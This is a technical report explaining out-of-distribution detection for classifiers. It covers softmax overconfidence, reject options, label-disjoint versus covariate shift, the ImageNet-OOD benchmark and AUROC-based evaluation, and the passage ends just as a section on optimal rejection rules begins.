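# Out-of-distribution detection as an accept-or-reject decision: new classes, covariate shift and uncertainty scores

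## Why a classifier answers even when no answer is right

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the machine learning task of deciding, for each input to a trained model, whether the training covered inputs of that kind. If it did not, the system withholds its prediction. Most work on the task concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. Given a photograph of something outside its list, an ordinary classifier still returns a category from the list, often with a high probability. An OOD detector adds a decision to accept or reject the input, usually by computing one number per input, called an uncertainty score, and comparing it with a threshold.

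The need for out-of-distribution detection arises in ordinary products. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), describes a food classifier to which users upload selfies, for which no dish is the right label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), describes a case with higher stakes, in which a self-driving car with a sign detector built for the European market encounters a Chinese traffic sign.

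### Inputs, labels and the training distribution

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label y from a fixed set. To build a classifier with two labels, cat and dog, developers start with a training set of photographs paired with their correct labels and adjust the model's parameters until its outputs match those labels well.

Statistical theory treats the pairs as random draws from a joint distribution P(X, Y), and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) sets up the problem the same way. The joint distribution fixes the probability of every combination of input and label. It covers how often a photograph shows a cat rather than a dog, and what photographs of cats tend to look like. Nobody can write this distribution down for real photographs, and the training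 set is only a sample from it. Researchers call the distribution the training distribution, or the in-distribution (ID). For the cat-and-dog classifier, it gives the label "aeroplane" a probability of zero.

Developers normally test a classifier on labelled examples that they kept out of training. A good result is evidence about future inputs only if those inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Assuming that they are is called the closed-world assumption. Hodge and colleagues note that system developers often make it for training, test and run-time data. Denzler, Rodner and colleagues write in *Beyond the closed-world assumption* that, under this assumption, an object recognition system assigns each test image to the most plausible class in a fixed set.

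If the assumption holds, it makes sense for a classifier to always answer. Every input has a correct label on the list, so a "neither" option would be useless, and choosing the most probable label given the input leads to the fewest errors. But test data that satisfy the same assumption can't reveal what happens when it fails. For example, a 99% score on held-out photographs of cats and dogs doesn't measure how the classifier handles aeroplanes, because the held-out photographs contain none.

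In practice, a classifier can receive inputs that belong to none of the classes it was trained on. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, gives two reasons from work on software that reads scanned documents. Some problems, such as recognizing Chinese characters, have so many classes that a realistic training set will miss some of the rare ones. Scanning software also sometimes divides a page wrongly, so the classifier receives half a symbol, or two symbols stuck together, which belong to no class.

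### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a typical neural network classifier produces one real number for each label. These numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative and of any size, and a higher logit favours its label. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities. For N labels with logits z_1 to z_N, the probability of label k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_N)]

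The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the N probabilities sum to one. The total includes only the known labels, so the classifier can't assign probability to any other kind of object.

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier receives a photograph of an aeroplane. The network computes logits from whatever shapes and textures an image contains, so its last layer still produces them, say 4 for cat and 1 for dog. The exponentials are exp(4) ≈ 54.6 and exp(1) ≈ 2.7, which total 57.3. Dividing 54.6 by 57.3 gives 0.95, so the classifier assigns 95% probability to cat and the other 5% to dog.

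A few other pairs of logits show what softmax keeps and what it throws away:

| Logit for cat | Logit for dog | Probability of cat | Probability of dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 0 | −3 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 1 | 98% | 2% |
| −3 | −3 | 50% | 50% |

The softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Subtracting 4 from both, as in the second row, leaves the probabilities unchanged because the same factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. So if low logits for both labels indicated that the image resembled neither animal, softmax would remove that information. With N labels, the top probability also cannot fall below 1/N. The last row shows this minimum for two labels, which is 50%, when the network has no preference.

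The third row shows how quickly the probabilities change. Adding 1 to a logit multiplies its exponential by about 2.7. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many of classifiers' unwarranted high-confidence predictions to this fast growth. Small additions to the logits change the output a lot, and the probabilities are rarely spread evenly across the labels. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave the top digit a probability of 91% on average.

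When a cat-or-dog classifier labels an aeroplane "95% cat", the score means at best that if the image showed either a cat or a dog, it would more likely be a cat. That condition can be left out in a closed world, where every image shows one or the other, but it is false for an aeroplane. Even this reading is generous, because the training data contained nothing resembling an aeroplane on which to check the classifier's probabilities.

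Bendale and Boult (2015) report in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that even networks trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection gave every label a low probability for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. In their examples, a picture of rocks was labelled "baseball", and a fish from outside the training classes was labelled "hammerhead shark". They also looked at "fooling" images, which researchers construct to score highly for a class that people don't see in them. Many of these produced unusually low activations for the other classes. Bendale and Boult think the likely reason is the softmax denominator, because lowering the other activations raises the probability of "baseball" without making the image look any more like a baseball.

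The same problem occurs in classifiers that don't use softmax, such as k-nearest-neighbour. This classifier finds the k training examples closest to the input and takes each label's share of them as its probability. The shares sum to one and don't depend on how far away the neighbours are. Dalitz gives the example of a broken symbol from a Greek chant book of 1847. The classifier divides all the probability for each fragment among the proper symbols, leaving none for the possibility that the fragment is not a whole symbol.

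Support vector machines (SVMs), an older kind of classifier, have a similar problem for a geometric reason. A basic linear SVM divides the input space with a flat boundary and gives everything on one side the same label. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues point out in *Toward Open Set Recognition* that this includes points very far from any training example. Like softmax classifiers, SVMs have a fixed list of labels and must choose one of them.

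Adding a third label, "neither", would require training examples that are hard to get. Dalitz argues that the distribution of the unknown class is itself unknown, so nobody can estimate it from training data as they can estimate what cats look like. Developers can collect pictures of particular things they want the classifier to ignore, and Bendale and Boult accept that it is always possible to train an "other" class on them, but add that no such collection can contain every kind of unknown object.

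### Letting a system reject an input

The alternative is to keep the classifier as it is and allow the system around it to withhold the answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, define such a system as a pair, a predictor h and a rejector r. The complete model m works as follows:

m(x) = h(x) if the rejector accepts x, and m(x) = ∅ if it does not

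The symbol ∅ stands for "no prediction". The system can output it even if it is not one of the classes the predictor learned. In the aeroplane case, the softmax layer would still assign 95% to cat, but the user would never see that prediction.

The rejector can be a separate filter that inspects inputs before they reach the predictor, so developers can add it to an existing model without retraining anything. It can also run after the predictor and use the predictor's output, such as its probabilities. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a third design, in which developers train prediction and rejection together as parts of a single model. This lets each part adapt to the other, but it takes more work and sometimes requires a new learning algorithm.

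A rejection is useful only if it leads to a sensible next step, which depends on the application. Often the case goes to a person. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe a medical diagnosis model that should flag difficult cases for a human but instead classifies them with high confidence, so no one reviews them. *Learning with Rejection* mentions further medical tests, and a telephone system that routes the caller to a customer representative. The next step can also be automatic. The lecture slides *Classification Reliability and Reject Option* include further investigation by another system, which might be a slower, more accurate model that is impractical to run on every input.

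Vehicles are harder because they must act before the uncertainty is resolved. Yang and colleagues would have the car warn its driver and hand over control. A car with no driver needs another fallback, such as slowing to a safe stop. Hodge and colleagues say developers should specify before deployment what the system does immediately when a monitor raises an alert, how they will assess the alert's impact, and how they will fix the cause.

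A system that rejected every input would make no classification errors, but it would be useless. The case for rejection depends on abstaining being less harmful than a wrong answer, which *Learning with Rejection* argues is often true. It also depends on rejections being fairly rare. Hendrickx and colleagues count it as a benefit that only a small number of cases need human intervention, and that benefit disappears if the rejector sends people half the workload.

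### Where the task came from

People have used outlier detection for centuries, long before machine learning, according to Hodge and Austin's *A survey of outlier detection methodologies* (2004). They take their definition from the statistician Frank Grubbs, who in 1969 described an outlier as an observation that appears to "deviate markedly from other members of the sample". At first, people mostly used outlier detection to clean up existing data sets.

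The reject option has a separate origin in pattern recognition, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out how a system's error rate and rejection rate depend on each other when it rejects any input whose most probable label is not probable enough. Chow assumed that all the classes were known, so the only reason to reject an input was doubt about which known class was right. The theory did not cover inputs that belonged to none of the known classes, such as an aeroplane.

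Dalitz reports that Dubuisson and Masson introduced a "distance reject" in 1993 for inputs so far from all the training data that they probably belong to none of the classes. A year later, Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* described novel inputs as an important source of error in neural networks and one obstacle to their use in industry. Bishop's test application was monitoring oil flow through pipelines.

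Computer vision researchers then took up the problem as open-set recognition. Scheirer and colleagues gave it its first formal statement in 2013, and insisted that returning the most likely class is not enough. They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are the ones the system has to identify. The cat-and-dog classifier has two training classes and two target classes. If testing includes only cats and dogs, openness is zero. Adding aeroplanes raises openness to about 11%, and with 100 classes in testing it reaches about 80%. Bendale and Boult brought the idea to deep networks with a replacement for softmax called OpenMax. For each class, OpenMax stores the average pattern of last-layer activations over correctly classified training images. When a new input's activations lie far from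 the averages for its highest-scoring classes, OpenMax moves probability from those classes to an extra "unknown" label, so the probabilities of the known classes no longer have to sum to one.

The name "out-of-distribution detection" comes from an October 2016 preprint by Hendrycks and Gimpel, though Yang and colleagues date the term to 2017, when the paper appeared at a conference. The paper set out standard tasks and measurements for the problem and offered a simple baseline, the top softmax probability, for later methods to beat. It also tied the problem to AI safety, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda that Dario Amodei and colleagues had published a few months earlier. The concern was that classifiers tend to give confident but badly wrong answers when the inputs change.

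Hendrycks and Gimpel ask whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. This broad question covers both a blurred photograph of a training class, such as a cat, and a sharp photograph of a new class, such as an aeroplane. Yang and colleagues report that most later work uses a narrower definition, in which an input is OOD when its true label is not among the training labels.

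## Which inputs count as out-of-distribution: new labels versus covariate shift

Under the narrower definition, whether an input is OOD depends on two sets of labels. Y_ID contains the labels in the training data, and Y_OOD contains the labels of the inputs that the system should reject. The sets must have no member in common:

Y_ID ∩ Y_OOD = ∅

For the cat-and-dog classifier, Y_ID is {cat, dog}. A photograph of an aeroplane is OOD because "aeroplane" is not in that set, while a photograph of a dog is in-distribution however unusual the dog looks. Recent work still uses this definition. For example, *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Yang, 2026) describes OOD inputs as coming from a distribution whose labels do not overlap with the training labels. Most papers call the appearance of new classes "semantic shift", but "label-disjoint shift" is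 more precise.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, set out the whole task. They number the known labels from 1 to K and assume that ID inputs and their labels come from one joint distribution, D_ID. OOD inputs come from another, D_OOD, whose labels all lie outside 1 to K. A deployed system receives a mixture of the two:

D_test = (1 − π) D_ID + π D_OOD

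Here π is the share of OOD inputs, which is at least zero and less than one. Nobody knows π in advance, and the system receives the inputs without their labels. It has to label each ID input correctly and detect each OOD input. It doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of OOD input, so Fang and colleagues put them all in one extra class, K + 1. For the cat-and-dog classifier, K is 2, so aeroplanes, foxes and selfies all have label 3.

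This extra label is used only to check the system's answers. The training data contain no examples of it, so it differs from the trained "other" class that Bendale and Boult considered.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Test inputs can also differ from the training inputs when no new class has appeared. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same:

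P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x)

"Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give an example of covariate shift in which a classifier trained on photographs of dogs sitting in front of grass receives one of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog". Changes of artistic style are also covariate shifts, as are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model.

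In label shift, the known classes become more or less common, while the photographs within each class look the same. Suppose half the training photographs showed cats, and an animal shelter then uses the classifier on an intake that is 90% cats. The class probabilities P(y) have changed, but every photograph is still of a kind included in the training data.

The terms are easy to confuse because the survey by Yang and colleagues uses "semantic (label) shift" for new classes and writes the condition as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y). That formula alone also fits the animal shelter, but the survey's text also says that the labels of OOD samples should not overlap with the training labels, which excludes the shelter.

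Other papers define semantic shift through P(y | x). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines it as a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays the same. Read literally, this covers old inputs with new labels, as when an email provider changes which newsletters it counts as spam. It doesn't cover a new class such as aeroplanes, which changes P(x). Tamang and colleagues allow P(x) to change or stay the same, so their definition can include a fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier.

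It is hard to define new classes by a change in P(y | x). If the training distribution gives fox photographs a probability of zero, it doesn't determine P(y | x) for them, so there is nothing to compare. If we instead assume a fixed rule that always labels a fox photograph "fox", P(y | x) never changes, and the arrival of foxes counts as covariate shift. Comparing the training and test label sets avoids both problems.

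### Why a change in the inputs is not enough

A new class changes the distribution of inputs as well as the distribution of labels. The reason is that P(x) is an average over the classes:

P(x) = Σ_y P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) is the sum over classes of P(x | y) weighted by P(y), so it normally changes when the class proportions change or a new class appears. Detecting a change in P(x) therefore does not identify which kind of shift caused it.

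For a small example, take one feature of a photograph, whether it shows grass. Suppose that half the training photographs are of cats and half of dogs, and that grass appears in 20% of the cat photographs and 60% of the dog photographs. Three different changes can then have the same effect:

| Change after training | Calculation | Photographs with grass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% | 40% |
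| Label shift: dogs rise to three quarters | 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% | 50% |
| New class: a quarter are horses, 80% of them on grass | 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% | 50% |
| Covariate shift: people take more photographs outdoors | The share of grass rises directly | 50% |

Someone who counted only grass would see the same rise each time. A whole photograph contains far more information, and a person could pick out the horses, but they would be using knowledge of what cats, dogs and horses are, which the change in P(x) doesn't supply.

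Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove a related limit for any detector that reduces an input to one number. Suppose many different inputs receive the same score. A new distribution could make some of those inputs more common and others rarer while keeping their total probability the same, which would leave the distribution of scores unchanged. Jaziri and colleagues shift the probability in two different ways to construct two new distributions that cannot be distinguished by score from each other or from the training distribution. The proof shows that such distributions exist for almost any score, but not that a real new class, such as foxes, would be one of them.

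The experiments, which are closer to practice, used models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The models were tested on images of butterflies and handwritten digits, and on flipped or adversarially altered images from the training classes. The detectors separated most of these sets from the CIFAR-10 test images well. But the sets' scores overlapped heavily, and using the scores to identify which set an image came from was much less accurate.

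A shift is a difference between two distributions, but a detector has to judge one input at a time. Jaziri and colleagues describe this decision as a hypothesis test on whether a single sample x came from the training distribution or from some other distribution. One sample is often weak evidence. The dog in the raincoat might come from a new source of photographs or be a rare photograph from the old source, and the picture may not show which. Label shift is even harder to detect from one input, because each cat at the shelter could have appeared in the training data and only a count over many photographs would reveal the change.

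Under the label-disjoint definition, a single input can be OOD by itself. If the label set is {cat, dog}, a photograph of an aeroplane is OOD regardless of which other photographs arrive with it. The detector still has to infer this from the pixels, but there is a correct answer.

### Which inputs the system should reject

*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) uses separate symbols for three distributions: the training data, data from known classes with noise or corruption, and data from no known class. The detector's task is to flag only the data from no known class. Combining the two kinds of change gives four cases for the cat-and-dog classifier:

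| | Familiar appearance | Changed appearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known class** | A dog on grass: accept | A dog in a raincoat against a dark background: accept |
| **New class** | A fox on grass: reject | A pencil sketch of a fox: reject |

Whether to accept an input depends only on whether its class was in the training data. If the training classes include dogs but not foxes, the system should accept a dog in a raincoat and reject a fox on grass. A system that rejected every unusual image would wrongly reject the dog, and one that accepted every familiar-looking image would wrongly accept the fox.

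Researchers have not always wanted a detector to accept a known class with an unfamiliar appearance, such as a dog in a raincoat. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel counted inputs from any different distribution as OOD, and several of their tests contained no new labels. They trained a classifier to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, then used customer reviews of products and short extracts from professional film reviews as OOD data, though these are also positive or negative. In another test, they trained a program to mark parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles and used text from weblogs, which contains the same parts of speech, as OOD data.

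Hendrycks and Gimpel measured success with AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input. Guessing gives 50%. Their baseline reached 95% on the product reviews. Under the label-disjoint definition this would be a bad result, because the classifier's two labels fit those reviews and the system should accept them. The baseline reached 80% on words from tweets but only 61% on words from weblogs, which they attribute to weblogs being closer in style to newswire. So style affected these results, which is desirable under the 2016 definition but not under the later one.

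The same paper also tested new labels. In one test, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 subjects from a collection of newsgroup posts and used five other subjects as OOD data. Later researchers mostly kept this kind of test and dropped the others, but they didn't all agree about covariate shift. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) report that the 2020 paper introducing the detection method Generalized ODIN counted all covariate-shifted examples as OOD.

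*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that images of known classes should count as in-distribution (ID) even when their appearance has changed through covariate shift. According to the paper, existing benchmarks either left these images out or treated them as OOD. Treating them as OOD conflicts with a basic aim of machine learning, which is to build models that work beyond the exact conditions of their training. The proposed benchmarks therefore include these images as ID.

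This argument is convincing for a general photo classifier, since a dog detector that works only on grass isn't much use. It is weaker where mistakes have serious consequences or where nobody expects the model to transfer. For such cases, the survey by Yang and colleagues defines OOD more broadly, as any input to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Its examples include medical image classifiers, which may need to reject anything that deviates from the training distribution, and a game-playing program trained in one environment, which should refuse to act in a different one. In these applications, the desired decision for the dog in the raincoat would change from accept to reject.

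Under the broader definition, the people who deploy a model have to decide which changes it should handle, so the same X-ray from a new brand of scanner could be OOD in one hospital and ID in another. "Cannot generalize" also depends on what a particular model can do. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) goes further and defines the examples to reject by reference to the deployed model. By contrast, the label-disjoint definition needs only the list of labels, so two models trained on the same classes have the same OOD inputs.

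### When it is unclear whether a class is new

The label-disjoint definition works best when any two labels are clearly the same or clearly different. Real categories overlap, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky had to deal with this when they built the ImageNet-OOD test set. They wanted new classes with a familiar appearance, like the fox on grass. The known classes were the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, and the new ones came from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. The photographs in both were gathered in the same way, which limits differences in appearance.

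ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K both take their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. ImageNet-1K has a class called "ice cream", and ImageNet-21K has a broader one called "frozen dessert". A photograph labeled "frozen dessert" may well show ice cream, but a simple comparison of label sets would count every such photograph as OOD. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore removed every class that WordNet places above or below a known class. An earlier test set, ImageNet-O, had used "pastry dough" as a new class even though ImageNet-1K contains "dough".

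WordNet does not record every such relation. For instance, cattle are herbivores, but "herbivore" does not appear above "cattle" in the hierarchy. These gaps arise because WordNet sorts living things partly by biological rank and partly by everyday categories. The researchers therefore excluded all classes under "organism".

This left 5,074 candidates. Comparing each with all 1,000 known classes would have taken about five million comparisons, so the researchers looked only at "sister" classes, which share a direct parent with a known class. The sisters of "microwave", for example, include "food processor" and "ice maker", because all three are directly under "kitchen appliance". This shortcut reduced the candidates to 2,874 and the comparisons to 13,831. It relies on the assumption that classes in different branches are rarely confused.

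Violas and violins raise a different problem. Under the definition, a viola is OOD for a classifier with a violin class but no viola class. However, people can hardly tell the two apart in photographs unless they see them side by side and can compare their sizes. Some photographs labelled "viola" therefore probably show violins, and a detector that correctly accepted one of these would be scored as wrong. "Aqualung" and "scuba diver" are far apart in WordNet, but nearly every photograph of an aqualung, a breathing apparatus, shows a diver wearing one. To catch cases like this, the researchers inspected the 1,000 candidate images that a neural network placed closest to ImageNet-1K photographs.

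ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Selecting the classes by hand took 20 hours, and a final review took six more. On this set, newer detectors did little or no better than the top softmax probability. The researchers removed ambiguous classes, such as violas and frozen desserts, so the set tests detectors on relatively clear cases. A deployed system would still receive images from the ambiguous classes.

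### Whether a cat is new to a dog-versus-vehicle classifier

The training data can also leave it unclear whether an input is OOD. Suppose a classifier is trained only on photographs labelled "dog" or "vehicle". A cat fits neither label, so it is OOD. But a rule that separates animals from vehicles would label the training photographs just as well as one that separates dogs from vehicles. If the classifier has in effect learned "animal", a cat is an unfamiliar example of a known class, and accepting it looks reasonable.

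Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call this a semantically-grounded covariate shift. They used WordNet to widen each known class to the most general category that still separated it from the other known classes, then excluded new classes that fell inside a widened one. If the known classes were dogs and vehicles, this would exclude cats.

*Semantic or Covariate?* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same problem mathematically. In its example, a classifier is trained on either several dog breeds as separate classes or a single class "dog" alongside other objects. It is then tested on a beagle, a breed missing from its training data. Separating the breeds requires the classifier to learn the differences between them, which could help it detect that the beagle is new, whereas a single "dog" label doesn't require it to learn those differences.

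To make this exact, they suppose that the inputs from each class i form a round cloud of points, a Gaussian distribution with centre μ_i. The differences between the centres define what they call the semantic space:

S = span{μ_1 − μ_2, μ_2 − μ_3, …, μ_(k−1) − μ_k}

The span contains every direction you can reach by scaling and adding these differences. The remaining directions form the covariate space. Under some simplifying assumptions, including that the classes are balanced, a linear classifier trained on the known classes provably ignores the covariate space. So if a new class has the same position within the span as a known class, the classifier's outputs for the two classes have the same distribution. Post-hoc detectors, which leave a trained classifier unchanged and work from its outputs, then can't distinguish the two classes.

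In a two-dimensional example, suppose dogs are centred at (3, 0) and vehicles at (−3, 0). The difference between the centres is horizontal, so S is the horizontal direction and the classifier ignores vertical position. A cat at (3, 4) is far from both classes, but it gets the same outputs as a dog at (3, 0) because their horizontal positions match. If rabbits, centred at (3, −4), are added as a third training class, the difference between dogs and rabbits is vertical. S then becomes the whole plane, and the cat no longer coincides with any known class. The change to the training labels makes the cat detectable, at least in principle, even though its position stays the same.

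In an experiment with artificial four-dimensional data, three post-hoc detectors did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 51% to 52%, when the new class differed only in the covariate space. Their AUROCs were 73% to 80% when it also differed in the semantic space.

Long and colleagues conclude that tests of post-hoc detectors should use only "tractable" OOD classes, whose centres lie at least a set distance from every known centre within S. This is a fair rule for comparing such detectors, but it doesn't settle what a system should reject. If someone photographs a cat and the classifier answers "dog", the answer is wrong whether or not the classifier could have detected the error. The proof also applies only to detectors that work from the classifier's outputs. A separate filter that examined the photograph itself could still use the vertical direction. For the user, the list of labels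 is therefore a better guide to what the system should reject, provided that its writers meant "dog" and not "animal".

### Degrees of novelty, several labels and no label

Some of these borderline cases may have no definite answer. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Long, Zhang and colleagues compare the question to the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and no single grain marks the point where it stops being a heap. They argue that, similarly, nobody can specify exactly how different an image must be from the ID data to count as OOD. Some benchmarks treat "African bush elephant" as a new class when "African elephant" is a known one, and "corn" can overlap with "food".

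They instead measure how far each image is from the training data. They use CLIP, a vision-language model that represents images and written descriptions in a shared feature space, and split its features into a part for meaning and a part for appearance. An image's semantic shift is its distance from the nearest training image in the part for meaning. They compute covariate shift the same way from the part for appearance. They divide ImageNet-21K into 64 groups, using eight levels of each shift. Most of the detectors they tested gained nearly 40 percentage points of AUROC between the smallest semantic shift and the largest, so a single average over "OOD images" can hide large differences in performance. However, the measurements depend on how CLIP represents similarity, and a system must still accept or reject each image.

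An image can also have more than one correct label. Long and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an athlete wearing a T-shirt. If its label in the collection is "athlete" and the classifier has a class for "T-shirt" but not for "athlete", the photograph will count as OOD in a benchmark even though it shows a known class. One remedy is to list everything an image shows and call it OOD only if the list contains no known class. That works for the athlete, but it would also make a street scene with a small dog in one corner ID for the cat-and-dog classifier. The system should accept that scene if users want to know whether a photograph contains a dog anywhere, but not if they want to know what the photograph is mainly about.

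At the other extreme, an image may show no object at all, like the random noise that Hendrycks and Gimpel fed to their digit classifier. Its label isn't in Y_ID, but only because it has none. The extra class K + 1 covers such images if it means "none of the known labels" rather than "some other object".

Adding noise to a photograph can gradually turn a known class with a changed appearance into an input with no usable label. A slightly grainy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and the system should accept it. If the noise increases until nobody can tell whether the animal is a dog or a cat, P(y | x) is different from what it was for the clear photograph. With enough noise, the picture is indistinguishable from one that never showed an animal. The two-by-two table doesn't show at what point the label stops being usable.

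### Neighbouring tasks

Several other fields study inputs that don't fit the training data. The survey by Yang and colleagues separates them mainly by what counts as unusual and by whether the system must also classify the ordinary inputs:

| Task | What counts as ordinary | What the system looks for | Must it also name the known class? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anomaly detection | One idea of "normal" | Departures from it, in appearance or in class | No |
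| Novelty detection | One or more known classes | New classes | No |
| Open-set recognition | Several known classes | New classes | Yes |
| OOD detection, label-disjoint | Usually several known classes | New classes | Usually |

Anomaly detection is common in factories, where inspectors want to find scratched parts even though a scratched part still belongs to the same class of object. In the two-by-two table, this would mean rejecting inputs that belong to a known class but look different. Users of novelty detection often see new classes more positively, as material to learn from, and may add them to the model later.

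Open-set recognition is the most closely related task, and under the label-disjoint definition it has the same aim as OOD detection. The two have differed mainly in how researchers test their methods. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and using the other four as unknowns. OOD researchers usually take the unknowns from other datasets, which often changes the appearance of the images as well as the classes. Open-set researchers have also discouraged using extra training data, which some OOD methods rely on.

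Because of this difference in testing, Wang, Vaze and Han associate open-set recognition with semantic shift and OOD detection with covariate shift. That division fits some of the benchmarks but conflicts with the label-disjoint definition. Wang and colleagues also found that methods that did well on one field's benchmarks tended to do well on the other's.

The separate names for these problems may matter less in future. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for papers using vision-language models at leading venues up to June 2024. They list 13 on OOD detection and none on open-set recognition. OOD researchers had adopted open-set recognition's style of test for their harder benchmarks.

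### When the user chooses the labels

Vision-language models also require a change to the definition of out-of-distribution. With CLIP, the user types the class names instead of taking them from a training set, and the model compares the photograph with each name. A user can build a cat-and-dog classifier this way without supplying any photographs of either animal.

CLIP's training data covered a vast range of subjects, very probably including aeroplanes, so an aeroplane is not new to the model, which may recognise it very well. Miyai and colleagues point out that older definitions of OOD therefore don't work for CLIP, both those based on a difference from the training distribution and the one based on what a model cannot or is not meant to generalize to. They define an OOD input for CLIP as one that belongs to none of the class names the user has provided.

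The formula Y_ID ∩ Y_OOD = ∅ still applies, but Y_ID is now the user's list of labels. If the user types "cat" and "dog", a photograph of an aeroplane is OOD, but it becomes ID if the user adds "aeroplane", without any retraining. The word "distribution" is misleading here because the decision depends on the user's labels, not on how common aeroplanes were in the training data. What counts as a changed appearance is also less clear when the user has supplied no photographs for comparison.

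Anomaly detection needs no such revision, according to Miyai and colleagues. A factory decides what a normal part looks like, so a scratched part is abnormal regardless of what the model saw in training.

Written class names remove some of the earlier ambiguity. A user who types "dog" and "vehicle" has asked for dogs, so a cat is OOD, even though a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles might have learned to separate animals from vehicles. Overlapping categories are still ambiguous. If the list contains "ice cream" but not "frozen dessert", the system should accept a photograph of ice cream and reject one of sorbet, unless the user considers sorbet a kind of ice cream.

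## Why the decision is binary, and what the best rule would be

A deployed system can either show the classifier's prediction for a photograph or withhold it. Even if it estimates a 70% chance that the photograph shows a known class, it must still decide whether to display "cat". *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) describes a reliable pipeline as one that makes this decision before using the network's prediction.

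Withholding the prediction is the right response to any new class, whether aeroplanes or foxes, so a system doesn't need a separate response for each. The model has "no hope of reaching a correct label" for any of them, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Fang and colleagues could therefore put every new class under the single label K + 1. Developers also need a detector because they can't anticipate new classes, which they would have to do if the detector had to name them.

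With u(x) for the uncertainty score and τ for the threshold, the usual rule, which Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) use in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, is:

reject x if u(x) > τ, and accept x if u(x) ≤ τ

### Two errors and how to measure them

| | Accept | Reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **ID input (a dog)** | Correct | False rejection |
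| **OOD input (an aeroplane)** | Miss | Correct |

The false rejection rate is the share of ID inputs that the system rejects, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Accepting a dog counts as correct even if the classifier then labels it "cat", because rejecting inputs the classifier is likely to mislabel is a separate problem with a different best rule. Raising the threshold lowers the false rejection rate and raises the miss rate, up to the point where the detector rejects nothing and misses every OOD input.

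To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs rejected against the share of ID inputs rejected at every threshold. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the system rejects nothing, to the top right, where it rejects everything. A score that ignores the input gives a diagonal line, while a perfect score gives a curve through the top left corner.

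AUROC, defined earlier as the probability that a random OOD input outscores a random ID input, is the area under this curve. Ties count as half, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) specify in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. Suppose three ID photographs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD photographs score 0.3 and 0.4. Of the six ID–OOD pairs, the OOD photograph scores higher in four and ties in one, so AUROC is (4 + 0.5) / 6 = 75%.

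AUROC averages over many thresholds, including some that nobody would use, such as those that reject half of all ordinary photographs. In this report, FPR95 is the miss rate at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. FPR stands for "false positive rate". "Positive" here means ID, so a false positive is an OOD input that the system accepts.

Papers differ on which class they count as positive. Li and colleagues use ID, while Paplhám and colleagues use OOD, so their false positive rate is the share of ID inputs rejected when the threshold rejects 95% of OOD inputs. The two quantities have the same name but can differ a lot for the same detector, as an example below shows. AUROC is safer to compare across papers, because swapping the positive class and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

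### The best rule when both distributions are known

Suppose someone knew exactly how often each kind of photograph occurs among ID inputs and among OOD inputs. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose also that the detector can see only a photograph's setting:

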